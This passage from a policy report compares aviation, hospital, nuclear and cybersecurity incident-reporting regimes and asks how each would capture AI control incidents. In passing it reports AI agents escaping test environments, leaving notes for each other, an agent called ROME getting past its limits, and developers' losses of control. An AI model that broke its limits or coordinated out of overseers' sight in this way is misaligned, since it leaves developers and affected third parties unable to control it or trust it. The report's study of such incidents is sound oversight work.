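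NASA also had to persuade people to use the system. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper from the ASRS programme, gives much of the credit to an advisory committee from across the industry. Its members helped design and oversee the system from the beginning, then recommended it to their own unions and associations, which pilots might listen to even if they distrusted the government.

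### One report from start to finish

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude, and her airliner climbs 400 feet above the level the controller assigned. The captain notices and descends to the assigned level. No other aircraft is near, and the passengers feel nothing. The first officer, the captain and the controller can each report this to ASRS, which also receives reports from cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators.

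She has a good reason to do it, because the FAA may have noticed the deviation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the FAA's promise not to fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
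- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

This protection spares the pilot the penalty, but the FAA can still find that she broke the rule, so it is narrower than "immunity" suggests. A second protection covers the report itself. NASA (2021) states that it will not hand over a qualifying report, and that the FAA will not use one for disciplinary action. But the FAA can still build a case from radar data or the controller's account.

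The first officer sends the form online or by post, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they can tell a routine slip from a sign of a more serious problem. If they need more detail, one of them can call her to ask, for example, whether the altitude display was hard to read.

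NASA then removes the details that would identify her or her airline, returns the strip to her as proof that she filed on time, and destroys the original report. She can use the strip if the FAA takes action against her, and NASA no longer has a record of her name that anyone could demand or steal. NASA can identify her only for as long as its analysts need to, and the report is effectively anonymous after that.

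If the report describes a hazard that an organisation could fix, NASA sends that organisation an alert, but ASRS cannot order anyone to act. In 2023 it warned the FAA that pilots and controllers had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by 5 October. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for part of the active taxiways.

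NASA keeps a basic classification of every report and puts the most useful ones in a public database. If several people describe the same event, analysts combine their reports into one record. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter that pilots at any airline can read, a source TWA's crews did not have in 1974.

### A hundred thousand reports a year

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,840 a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although the same newsletter lists 8,846 for February 2026. The cumulative total rose from about 2.07 million at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 million by April 2026, which implies at least 100,000 a year.

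Pilots send most of the reports. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% and private and other general aviation pilots sent 16%, while controllers and mechanics each sent about 3%. Pilots may see more incidents, but they also stand to gain a lot from the FAA's promise.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 36 alerts in that month, about one for every 246 reports. In the system's first quarter, 1,464 reports produced 130 alert bulletins, or one for every 11, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Early reporters may have been describing a backlog of obvious hazards. Many of today's reports probably concern familiar mistakes that need no urgent action, and some pilots may file mainly to protect themselves.

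### The compulsory schemes beside ASRS

ASRS would be a poor way to learn about crashes because its protection excludes accidents. Separate rules require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, which investigators then handle. ASRS collects reports of less serious events that might have led to an accident. Because the two systems serve different purposes, a pilot does not have to rely on a promise of leniency after a fatal accident.

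The European Union also requires reports of many less serious events. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other listed staff to report specified kinds of occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They usually report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. This is an event threshold, since a near-collision can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The regulation also provides for voluntary reports of other occurrences.

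Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national databases may not record personal details. The employer must also analyse the reported occurrence. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results, normally within three months.

The regulation shows that reports can be both compulsory and confidential. But the employer usually learns who sent the report, which ASRS is designed to avoid, so employees have to trust their managers to obey the law. European pilots have to report a near miss within days, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for AI lets developers leave most near misses unreported.

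### What the number of reports cannot show

In 2020, ASRS intake fell 39%, from 107,879 reports to 65,656. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop isn't evidence that pilots had become more careful. To calculate an incident rate from the reports, an analyst would need the number of flights and the share of incidents that people reported, and ASRS can't provide that share.

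People choose whether to file a report. A pilot has most reason to file when she has broken a rule and suspects that somebody noticed. She has less reason when the event was nobody's fault, and she can't report an event she didn't notice. The database may therefore overrepresent altitude mistakes compared with, for example, tiredness that caused no visible error. An airline with many reports might be careless, or its pilots might be more willing to report.

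A single report can still be valuable. One crew discovered that pilots could misread the approach to Dulles, and one warning about the mismatched charts was enough to get them corrected. Analysts can also look for patterns in how people make mistakes, but they can't use the database to tell how common a mistake is or whether it is becoming more common.

### Whether ASRS made flying safer

It seems plausible that ASRS would have prevented the crash of Flight 514, but nobody can be sure. The earlier crew had their near miss about 42 days before the crash. If they had used the full 10 days to file and the analysts had taken a working week to read the report, an alert could have gone out more than three weeks before the crash. The FAA would still have had to act on it, or the warning would have had to reach TWA's pilots some other way.

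NASA credits ASRS with contributing to crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions, and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical stages of flight. It also traces the origins of a collision-avoidance system to ASRS. However, NASA runs the programme, and other people and research contributed to all three changes. NASA concedes that "incidents and accidents prevented are unknowable".

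US flying did become much safer. AOPA writes that an air disaster occurred every year or so in the 1970s, and that the country recently went 15 years without a major crash. But it attributes the improvement to ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain, and to clearer communication between pilots and controllers. The crash of Flight 514 prompted work on both, as well as the calls for confidential reporting. Because these reforms began at about the same time, comparing accident rates before and after 1976 can't separate the effect of ASRS from the effects of the other reforms.

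The evidence is better for small improvements than for large ones. When an airport repaints a marking after an alert, the link between the report and the repair is clear. The first-quarter figures show that the FAA and others responded to 108 of the 130 bulletins, which suggests that recipients took the alerts seriously. But not every response leads to a repair, and a repair may not prevent a crash. ASRS probably made flying somewhat safer, at modest cost compared with rebuilding aircraft, but nobody has estimated how many accidents it prevented.

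### Checking hospital reports against patients' records

Hospitals offer a better test of whether people report incidents. If a patient gets an infection from a catheter, her medical record will usually show the fever, the laboratory test and the antibiotics even if no one files an incident report. Investigators can therefore count the events that staff did not report.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders checked their records for warning signs, such as a condition the patient did not have on arrival. Physicians then examined the suspicious cases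 and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

The investigators described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had recorded it. The systems had captured 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals gave an answer, or about 14%. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so the missing reports were not due to the lack of a channel. Staff were no better at reporting the most serious events, having reported only 2 of the 18 that left a patient dead or permanently disabled.

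The true capture rate might be a little higher. The investigators asked hospitals for the reports roughly two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. But hospitals would have had to lose or withhold more than 100 reports for the true rate to reach 50%.

The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), covered patients from October 2018. The table combines its results with details from the office's companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), and from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

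| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | Not a category | 16% |
| What counted as capture | A record in an incident reporting system | A record in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
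| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Investigated events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

HHS OIG says that the fall in missed harm events at hospitals, from 86% to 49%, suggests improvement, but the second study counted more ways of capturing events. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals had most often captured the events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Staff may have filed no more reports than before, while hospitals got better at finding harm in other ways.

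Even so, the broader measure may be more useful for AI developers. Like hospitals, they keep detailed records, and Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old transcripts, without waiting for an employee to come forward. An auditor could review a random sample of such transcripts and check which incidents the company had reported, as the inspector general did with medical records.

### Why hospital staff did not report

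In the hospital studies, staff usually failed to report events because they did not think there was anything to report, whereas the designers of aviation's reporting systems worried mainly that fear would keep people from reporting. Administrators in the 2012 study put 62% of all events in this group. In some cases nobody had made a visible error, and in others the harm was a known side effect or so common that staff had stopped noticing it. Another 25% were events that staff normally reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed that a colleague would do it.

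Training made a visible difference to what staff reported. They had reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are a frequent target of hospital safety campaigns. They had reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, although catheters are a common cause of harm. A fall happens at one moment in front of people who know it should be reported, whereas an infection develops over days and each nurse may see only part of it.

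The later study had similar findings. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and that for another 20% they could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying illness. Hospitals also defined harm differently, so the same injury could be reportable at one hospital but not at another.

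Neither study's published reasons include fear of punishment, but it may still have mattered. In the 2012 study, administrators were explaining why their own staff hadn't reported harm, and a nurse who was afraid of her manager would be unlikely to have told him. Failure to recognise harm can't explain all the missing reports either, because some unreported injuries were hard to overlook. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, the office's list of its studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital.

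Hospitals underreported even when the law required them to report. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the 2025 study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported 5. Two of the events they did not report to the states had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had misunderstood the criteria. One thought a patient had arrived with an infection, but she developed it more than three days after admission. Others could not tell the investigators whether they had sent a report.

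The earlier figures were worse. According to HHS OIG, 35 of the 293 events in the first study were subject to mandatory state reporting, but hospitals reported only 3 events to the states. For many events, no one considered whether the law required a report, because the hospital's own system had never recorded them. An authority that relies on an organisation's reports also depends on how well the organisation notices and records events.

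In 2012 the HHS inspector general recommended a common list of reportable events, and the two federal health agencies responsible agreed. In 2025 it was still recommending that they align their definitions of harm, and it lists that recommendation as unimplemented. A shared definition is hard to write because hospitals, states and insurers all have their own definitions to defend.

### Which conditions hold among frontier developers

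ASRS relies on a large number of possible reporters to keep each one anonymous. When it publishes a note from "a first officer on a Boeing 737", thousands of people fit the description. AI developers mostly lack this protection, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and few of their employees will know about any one incident. Perhaps a dozen people watch a particular test. If one of them reported that agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service, her managers could probably guess who she was, even if the recipient had removed every name.

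The second condition, that similar events happen often, holds at least partly. Anthropic and Meta both traced break-ins to mistakes that the same contractor, Irregular, made in setting up tests. As with the two flights at Dulles, a prompt warning from one company might have protected the other. Companies are also running more agents for longer, so events should be frequent. But models change much faster than airports do, so a warning about one model's behavior may be obsolete within months, although a warning about a badly configured test may be useful for years.

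The reports would also differ in kind. Reynard, then director of ASRS, observed in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that human error stood out more as a cause of accidents once aircraft and ground equipment improved. Much of the value of an ASRS report comes from the person who made the mistake explaining what she saw and why she acted. In a control incident, the agent took the action, and the engineer can only reconstruct its reasons from logs. But she can explain her own part, such as why she dismissed an alert or connected a test machine to the internet. A confidential channel would be most useful for this kind of information, which no transcript of the agent's actions contains.

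No US organization yet handles AI reports the way NASA handles aviation reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposes a voluntary AI reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS, with NIST in NASA's role. It estimates the cost at $10–25 million a year and suggests rewarding contributors with better access to the data.

However, Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking "steps" to limit retribution. This would undo much of the benefit of choosing an agency that does not regulate AI companies. Pilots trust ASRS because NASA will not give their reports to the enforcement agency. A developer would have little reason to prefer a neutral office that might forward its report to a prosecutor.

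A trusted recipient may not be enough. NASA also runs the confidential railway programme that only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies joined. Pilots can report to ASRS without waiting for their employer to sign up, and AI employees would need the same freedom.

Individual protection is the hardest condition to transfer. The FAA can offer to waive penalties because it controls pilots' licences. An engineer at an AI company doesn't need a licence, so no regulator has a penalty to waive for her. She is more likely to fear losing her job, being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or embarrassing the colleagues who approved the test. Whistleblower laws address some of these fears, but they are mostly written for people who accuse their employer of wrongdoing. An engineer who reports that she misread an alert is admitting her own mistake, and she may need protection from her employer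 as much as from the state.

These protections help only if people recognise what they have seen. In this respect, frontier developers are more like hospitals than airlines. A pilot usually finds out quickly that she is at the wrong altitude, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover its false homicide tip. Flores, commenting on Accascina's article on CircleID, gives another example. When an Alibaba agent called ROME got past its limits, the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent only after matching timestamps in the firewall records and training logs.

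Even if a developer's staff recognised the danger, ASRS's timetable might be too slow. If an engineer at OpenAI had understood the alert of 27 June 2026 and taken all 10 days allowed to file a confidential report, she would have filed it on 7 July. Analysts given five working days to read it might not have finished until 14 July, three days after the agents entered Hugging Face.

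## Mandatory security reports in nuclear power and critical infrastructure

If a cyberattack harms the safety functions of a US nuclear power plant, the company that runs the plant has one hour to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses it. Pilots, by contrast, can choose whether to report their mistakes to NASA. In nuclear power and other critical infrastructure, the operating company must report security events, so a report depends less on one employee's willingness to speak up. But the company still has to notice the event and accept that it meets the threshold.

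### The nuclear deadlines

The NRC's rule on cyber events, section 73.77 of Title 10 of the US federal regulations, sets a different reporting deadline for each kind of event (eCFR, *Cyber security event notifications*).

| What the plant learns | Time allowed | Written report within 60 days of the call? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack harmed safety, security or emergency functions | 1 hour | Yes |
| An attack could have harmed those functions | 4 hours | Yes |
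| Someone with access to the protected systems started an attack, or may have | 4 hours | Yes |
| The plant has told another public authority about a related event that is not otherwise reportable | 4 hours | No |
| Somebody may be gathering intelligence or planning an attack | 8 hours | No |
| The plant's own cybersecurity programme has a weakness or failure | 24 hours, in the site's records only | No |

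The second row makes some near misses reportable. Suppose a malicious program reaches a computer that controls a cooling pump while technicians have the pump disconnected for maintenance. The reactor is unaffected, but the plant must still report the attack within four hours because it could have harmed a safety function.

The eight-hour deadline covers an even earlier stage, such as a stranger asking a contractor which software runs the plant's security gates. An unrepaired flaw that nobody has tried to exploit goes only into the site's corrective action programme, where the plant records problems and tracks repairs. In Wei and Heim's terms, plants report near misses and harm to the NRC within hours but only record most hazards on site.

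An earlier version of the rule set an eight-hour deadline for reporting tampering and unauthorised access. After public comments, the NRC shortened the deadline to four hours and clarified that the provision meant attacks by people with physical or electronic access, according to OMB.report's *FINAL SS for Cyber Security Event Notifications Final Rule*, a copy of the agency's supporting statement. A shorter deadline makes sense for attacks by insiders because they are already past many of the plant's defences.

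This deadline also applies to suspected attacks. In the earlier example of the copied model weights, an alarm went off on 20 March, three weeks before an investigator confirmed the theft. If the same rule covered AI developers and the alarm gave the developer reason to suspect the engineer, the developer would have had to report the suspected theft on 20 March or early the next day.

Operators can meet such short deadlines because the first notice is only a telephone call. After the most serious attacks, the NRC may also ask the operator to keep the line open. The operator has 60 days to send a written report and must call again if it learns something significant in the meantime. If the event turns out not to meet the threshold, the operator can retract its report by telephone and explain why, so an operator that is unsure can call first and investigate afterwards.

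Staff also know which systems the rule covers, because plants have to identify in advance their digital systems connected with safety, security and emergency preparedness. In *Cybersecurity Event Notifications*, the NRC gives operators a method for sorting events and accepts the industry's own guide as an alternative. Ortega's list of triggers would give AI developers something similar.

The NRC separated the security notifications from a broader rule on reactor security in December 2008 and published the final cyber rule almost seven years later, in November 2015 (Federal Register, 2015). AI legislators could copy the rule's structure much faster, but they would first have to decide which functions of an AI company deserve this protection. Model weights and the barriers around test environments would be obvious candidates.

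### What stays secret, and how plants learn from one another

Some reports contain Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but sensitive detail about how a plant protects itself. The law restricts who may see it because it could help an attacker. Plants must normally send it over secure communications. If the secure line is unavailable, the plant must still call on time but leave out the protected details. In an emergency, NRC managers can tell the plant to pass on even classified information over an ordinary line.

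Under the rule, speed matters more than completeness and sometimes more than secrecy. An AI developer could likewise report an intrusion immediately and later send the description of the unrepaired weakness through a secure channel.

Like the NRC, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects accounts of what went wrong at nuclear plants. The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread the signs. Much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, whose operators had not received the warning. A warning had similarly failed to reach the crew of TWA Flight 514 before it crashed.

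The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects reports of events from its members, works out which ones could happen elsewhere and sends the lessons to the other plants. Teams that include staff from other operators also inspect each plant, and INPO gives the findings to the plant's managers in confidence. INPO cannot fine anyone, but company heads see how their plants compare with others, and the embarrassment may be enough to get a problem fixed.

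The NRC can see some of this material without publishing it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. If the court had ordered their release, INPO would have had a good reason to stop providing them.

INPO looks like a model for the industry's SAFE draft, but it has two advantages SAFE lacks. Every US company that runs nuclear power plants belongs to INPO, whereas the largest AI developers had not joined the alliance behind SAFE by October. INPO also works alongside a regulator that requires its own reports, so operators cannot satisfy the law by reporting only to their peers. Nuclear operators have less to fear from sharing information because they rarely compete directly, and they have reason to help each other because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all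 of them. AI developers face a similar shared risk but compete much more closely.

### A threshold that waits for the service to fail

The United Kingdom is a cautionary example of setting the threshold too high. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, and to some digital services, including cloud platforms. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, these organisations must tell their regulator within 72 hours about incidents that significantly affect the continuity of the service.

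This is an outcome threshold, where the outcome is an interruption of service rather than an injury. Suppose an intruder spends a month inside a water company's network, copies the passwords for its pumping stations and leaves. The company may have nothing to report under these regulations because the water keeps flowing. The regulator would learn of the intrusion only if the intruder returned and used the passwords to disrupt the supply.

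When the government reviewed the regulations in 2022, operators were reporting few incidents, and the continuity test is an obvious reason. The threats themselves were not rare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted an average of four "nationally significant" attacks a week in the year to September 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That count includes organisations outside the regulations, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of incidents that operators report. But a regulator that received few reports would badly underestimate the threat.

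The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend mandatory reporting to incidents likely to have a significant impact, even if the service is still running. Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. A water company would then probably have to report stolen passwords as soon as it discovered the intrusion if the thief could use them to interrupt the supply later.

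According to its published stages, the bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025, the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a House of Lords committee examined it in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was still before the Lords in October.

### Whether the UK bill reaches AI developers

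The bill would extend regulation to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs them only for its own computing. Operators based abroad would have to comply if they deliver the service in the UK. An AI developer that ran a large enough data centre in the UK would therefore fall under the bill.

But it would do so as a data centre operator. If an intruder copied the model weights of a developer renting space in a British data centre, the power, cooling and network connections would keep working, so the data centre's owner might have no incident to report. The developer might have its own duty to report if its service counts as cloud computing. The definition of cloud computing has caused uncertainty, and the bill tries to clarify it.

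Ministers have considered going further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures on 12 October. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at using the bill to strengthen protection against AI threats.

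Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out that the announcement contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also said any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. That would be a serious limitation, because victims often cannot tell whose AI agent broke in.

On 3 December the government announced another reporting duty. Medium and large private businesses will have to report ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand money. Smaller businesses will be able to report voluntarily. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's estimate that "significant cases of ransomware may currently go unreported each year".

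An event threshold suits ransomware because the attacker sends a demand, so the victim usually notices the attack. The company does not have to judge whether the disruption was significant or who was responsible. An AI agent that reads a few files on a university's server sends no demand. A rule for control incidents could define the event just as clearly and still produce few reports, because developers would have to find the incidents themselves.

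### The American rule for critical infrastructure

The United States is preparing a much broader reporting duty. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and held town halls in June 2026 to gather more comments. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) took the town halls as a sign that the final rule might be taking shape.

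CISA missed its September target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still under review on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, CISA encourages private companies to report voluntarily. The final text is not public, so the details below come from the act and the 2024 proposal.

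A company would have 72 hours to report an incident from the time it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment from the time it pays. If a hospital group concluded at noon on Monday that criminals had locked its patient records, and paid them at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the attack by noon on Thursday. The shorter deadline for payments gives investigators a better chance of tracing the money.

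The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company that discovers a six-month-old intrusion can still report it on time. It must send supplementary reports if it learns more.

The proposal covers companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care, finance and information technology. It exempts small businesses, though some would still have to report for other reasons. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). In the same proposal, it projected about 210,000 reports by the end of 2033. If these arrived evenly over eight years, CISA would receive roughly 26,000 a year, or about one for every 12 organisations.

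An incident qualifies only if it is substantial and "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it. A substantial incident could involve a large loss of confidentiality, a serious effect on safety or a significant interruption of business. The hospital group's attack clearly qualifies. The malicious program that reached a disconnected cooling pump might not, because the proposal, unlike the NRC's rules, has no tier for attacks that could have caused harm.

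### AI developers under CIRCIA

The proposal has no separate category for AI developers, but information technology is one of the 16 sectors. A frontier developer is unlikely to count as a small business, so the rule would probably cover the largest ones. They could still be excluded if CISA changes the size test. According to PolicyRisk's summary of a CISA notice, the agency's questions include which organisations the rule would cover only because of their size, whether to keep that test, and whether to write specific criteria for cloud providers. Without the size test, a developer might have to report only if it met a criterion for its sector, such as supplying software to the federal government.

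CIRCIA requires the organisation that experiences an incident to report it. If an outsider steals a developer's model weights, the developer has suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality and would probably have to report it, even if nobody is injured. California's law for AI developers would not require a report in that case, so a general cybersecurity rule could be more useful for weight theft than a law written for frontier AI.

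If the developer's agent breaks into another company, however, that company has experienced the incident, so CIRCIA would put the duty to report on it, even though it knows less about the agent than the developer does. The proposal mentions compromises involving third parties, but this refers to an intruder who gets in through a supplier. It would not obviously require the developer to report on itself.

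The act is harder to apply to an agent that takes over one of its own developer's systems. The act covers jeopardy "without lawful authority", and a company might argue that its own software, running on its own computers, had that authority. That argument would be weaker if the agent had used stolen credentials.

CISA updated its incident reporting form on 9 November. People filing a report state whether the incident involved malware, hacking, deception of staff or an insider. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, for attackers' methods. Standard terms help CISA recognise when the same intruder has attacked two companies. The categories MeriTalk lists do not include an AI agent that acts without instruction, so someone reporting such an incident might have to file it under hacking and explain the rest in words.

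### Protection for the report, not for the incident

CIRCIA gives companies more legal protection than any of the AI reporting rules now in force in California or the EU. The act exempts their reports from public-records requests. Reports, and drafts written solely to prepare them, may not serve as evidence in court, and nobody may sue a company merely for submitting a report. Regulators generally may not punish a company based on information they obtained only through its report to CISA.

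The exception is for regulators that let companies meet their reporting duties by reporting to CISA. Without it, a company could meet those duties with a single report that its regulator was not allowed to use.

This is close to the limited safe harbour that might persuade AI developers to report candidly. A patient of the hospital group could still sue over the attack and obtain the server logs, because the hospital did not create them for the report, but she could not use the hospital's report to CISA against it. If OpenAI's count of 80 losses of control had reached California through a channel with these protections, the attorney general could not have based his lawsuit on the report, though he could have looked for the underlying records.

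A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits when they share warnings with one another or the government. The protection covers technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, and the defences companies have used against the attack. The law, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, does not require anyone to report an incident.

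The 2015 law expired after ten years, on 1 October 2025. Six weeks later Congress revived it, but only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Protection after that date depends on further renewals. This makes the law a poor basis for a standing channel, because a developer's lawyers would have to check that it was in force before approving each exchange. Even when it is in force, the law may not cover an account of why an AI agent ignored its limits, since that is less clearly information about a cyber threat than a stolen password or a hostile address.

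### Public notice in four days and a call within the hour

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires public companies to publish cybersecurity incidents that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. Companies have four business days to do so after deciding that an incident is material. The attorney general can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

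The deadline for telling investors runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, which can be days after it discovers the incident. Suppose a company realises at noon on a Thursday that it has an intruder, and decides the following Wednesday that the incident is material. Under the proposed rule, it would owe CISA a confidential report by Sunday, but it could wait until the Tuesday after its decision to tell investors, nine days after the CISA deadline. The SEC requires companies to make the materiality decision without unreasonable delay.

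Materiality is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI incident is. An agent that escapes its test environment and reads files at a university might reveal a serious weakness in a developer's controls, yet have no visible effect on the profits of a company the size of Google or Meta. The public notice also only has to be useful to investors, so it can omit technical details that other developers would want.

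China has one of the shortest deadlines. Its national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report sufficiently serious incidents to their sector's authority and the police within one hour, while most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. Under the rules, an incident can result from an attack, human error or a software fault, but it must harm a network, its data or its services and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy.

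An AI developer that operates a network in China would probably be in the four-hour group. The definition doesn't require an outside attacker, so it could include damage by the developer's own agent. But it does require harm, so the rules combine a very short deadline with an outcome threshold. The authorities could learn quickly about an agent that had shut down a payment service but remain unaware of one that had tried and failed.

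A one-hour deadline is also much harder for an ordinary company to meet than for a nuclear plant. Plants have staff on duty all night, a dedicated telephone line and a list of the functions that matter. A company without these might send a nearly empty report or delay officially recognising the incident.

### Overload, duplicate reports and silence

Each regime has to keep recipients from getting more reports than they can handle and operators from filing the same report several times. It also needs a way to respond when an operator fails to report.

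| Regime | Limit on the number of reports | Several duties for one event | If the operator does not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Lesser weaknesses stay in site records | No separate report if another NRC rule already requires one | The NRC can fine the operator or act against its licence |
| UK regulations and bill | The impact must be significant | Cloud and data centre duties may overlap | Under the bill, fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover for serious breaches |
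| CIRCIA, as proposed | Most small companies and lesser incidents are exempt | A report to another agency can suffice if CISA has an agreement with it | CISA can ask questions, issue a subpoena and go to court |
| SEC | The incident must be material to investors | A confidential report elsewhere does not replace the public one | The SEC can take enforcement action |
| China | The incident must reach a set level of severity | Critical infrastructure operators tell both their sector authority and the police | Penalties are heavier if late or false reporting leads to serious harm |

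Duplicate reporting has been one of industry's main objections to CIRCIA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed duplicate reporting among the concerns companies might raise with the White House during its review. The exception for reports to other agencies will help only where CISA has signed an agreement with the agency involved. A frontier developer that reported to California or the AI Office in Brussels would presumably have to report to CISA as well.

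A nuclear plant that tells the FBI or local police about an event related to its cybersecurity programme must also tell the NRC within four hours, even if the event would not otherwise be reportable. This second notice takes only a telephone call, with no written follow-up, and it prevents the regulator from being the last to learn of the event. AI developers now have so many possible recipients for their reports that a similar rule could be useful, as long as one agency were responsible for receiving the calls.

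If plants record minor events only on site and each considers its own problem trivial, the NRC may notice a pattern across several plants late or not at all. INPO's exchange of lessons partly makes up for this. AI developers that kept their own lists of minor control incidents would need a similar exchange.

CIRCIA is unusual in making it safer for a company to report an incident than to stay silent. The act sets no fixed fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can request information and, if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. Information provided under subpoena lacks much of the protection that a timely report would have had, and CISA may pass it to regulators or prosecutors. China's rules instead encourage reporting by letting authorities reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions,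 reported on time and handled the incident properly.

Both approaches depend on the authority suspecting something. CISA may hear about an attack on a hospital from patients, journalists or a security firm, but it has no obvious way to learn about an AI agent that broke its limits inside a developer's own network. The NRC is better placed because its inspectors work at the plants, where they can read the corrective action records and ask why a particular entry was never reported by telephone. No American agency has inspectors stationed at an AI developer.

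## Which AI incidents each kind of channel would catch

California's and the EU's AI rules have no equivalent to the nuclear rule for attacks that could have caused harm or to NASA's voluntary channel for individuals. The table below shows which of the ten incidents these two and the four AI thresholds would each catch. An incident counts as "caught" if it falls within the channel's scope once somebody at the company knows the facts, whether or not anyone reported it.

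The comparison also assumes that each channel existed at the time and applied to the company. This is generous to California's channel, because half of the ten cases involved models from Anthropic or Google, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under the act were xAI and OpenAI.

As adapted here, the nuclear column covers any attack, or any action by an agent, that harmed or could have harmed model weights or the barriers around test environments.

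| Incident | California | EU Code | Federal control incident | SAFE draft | Nuclear-style tier | ASRS-style channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
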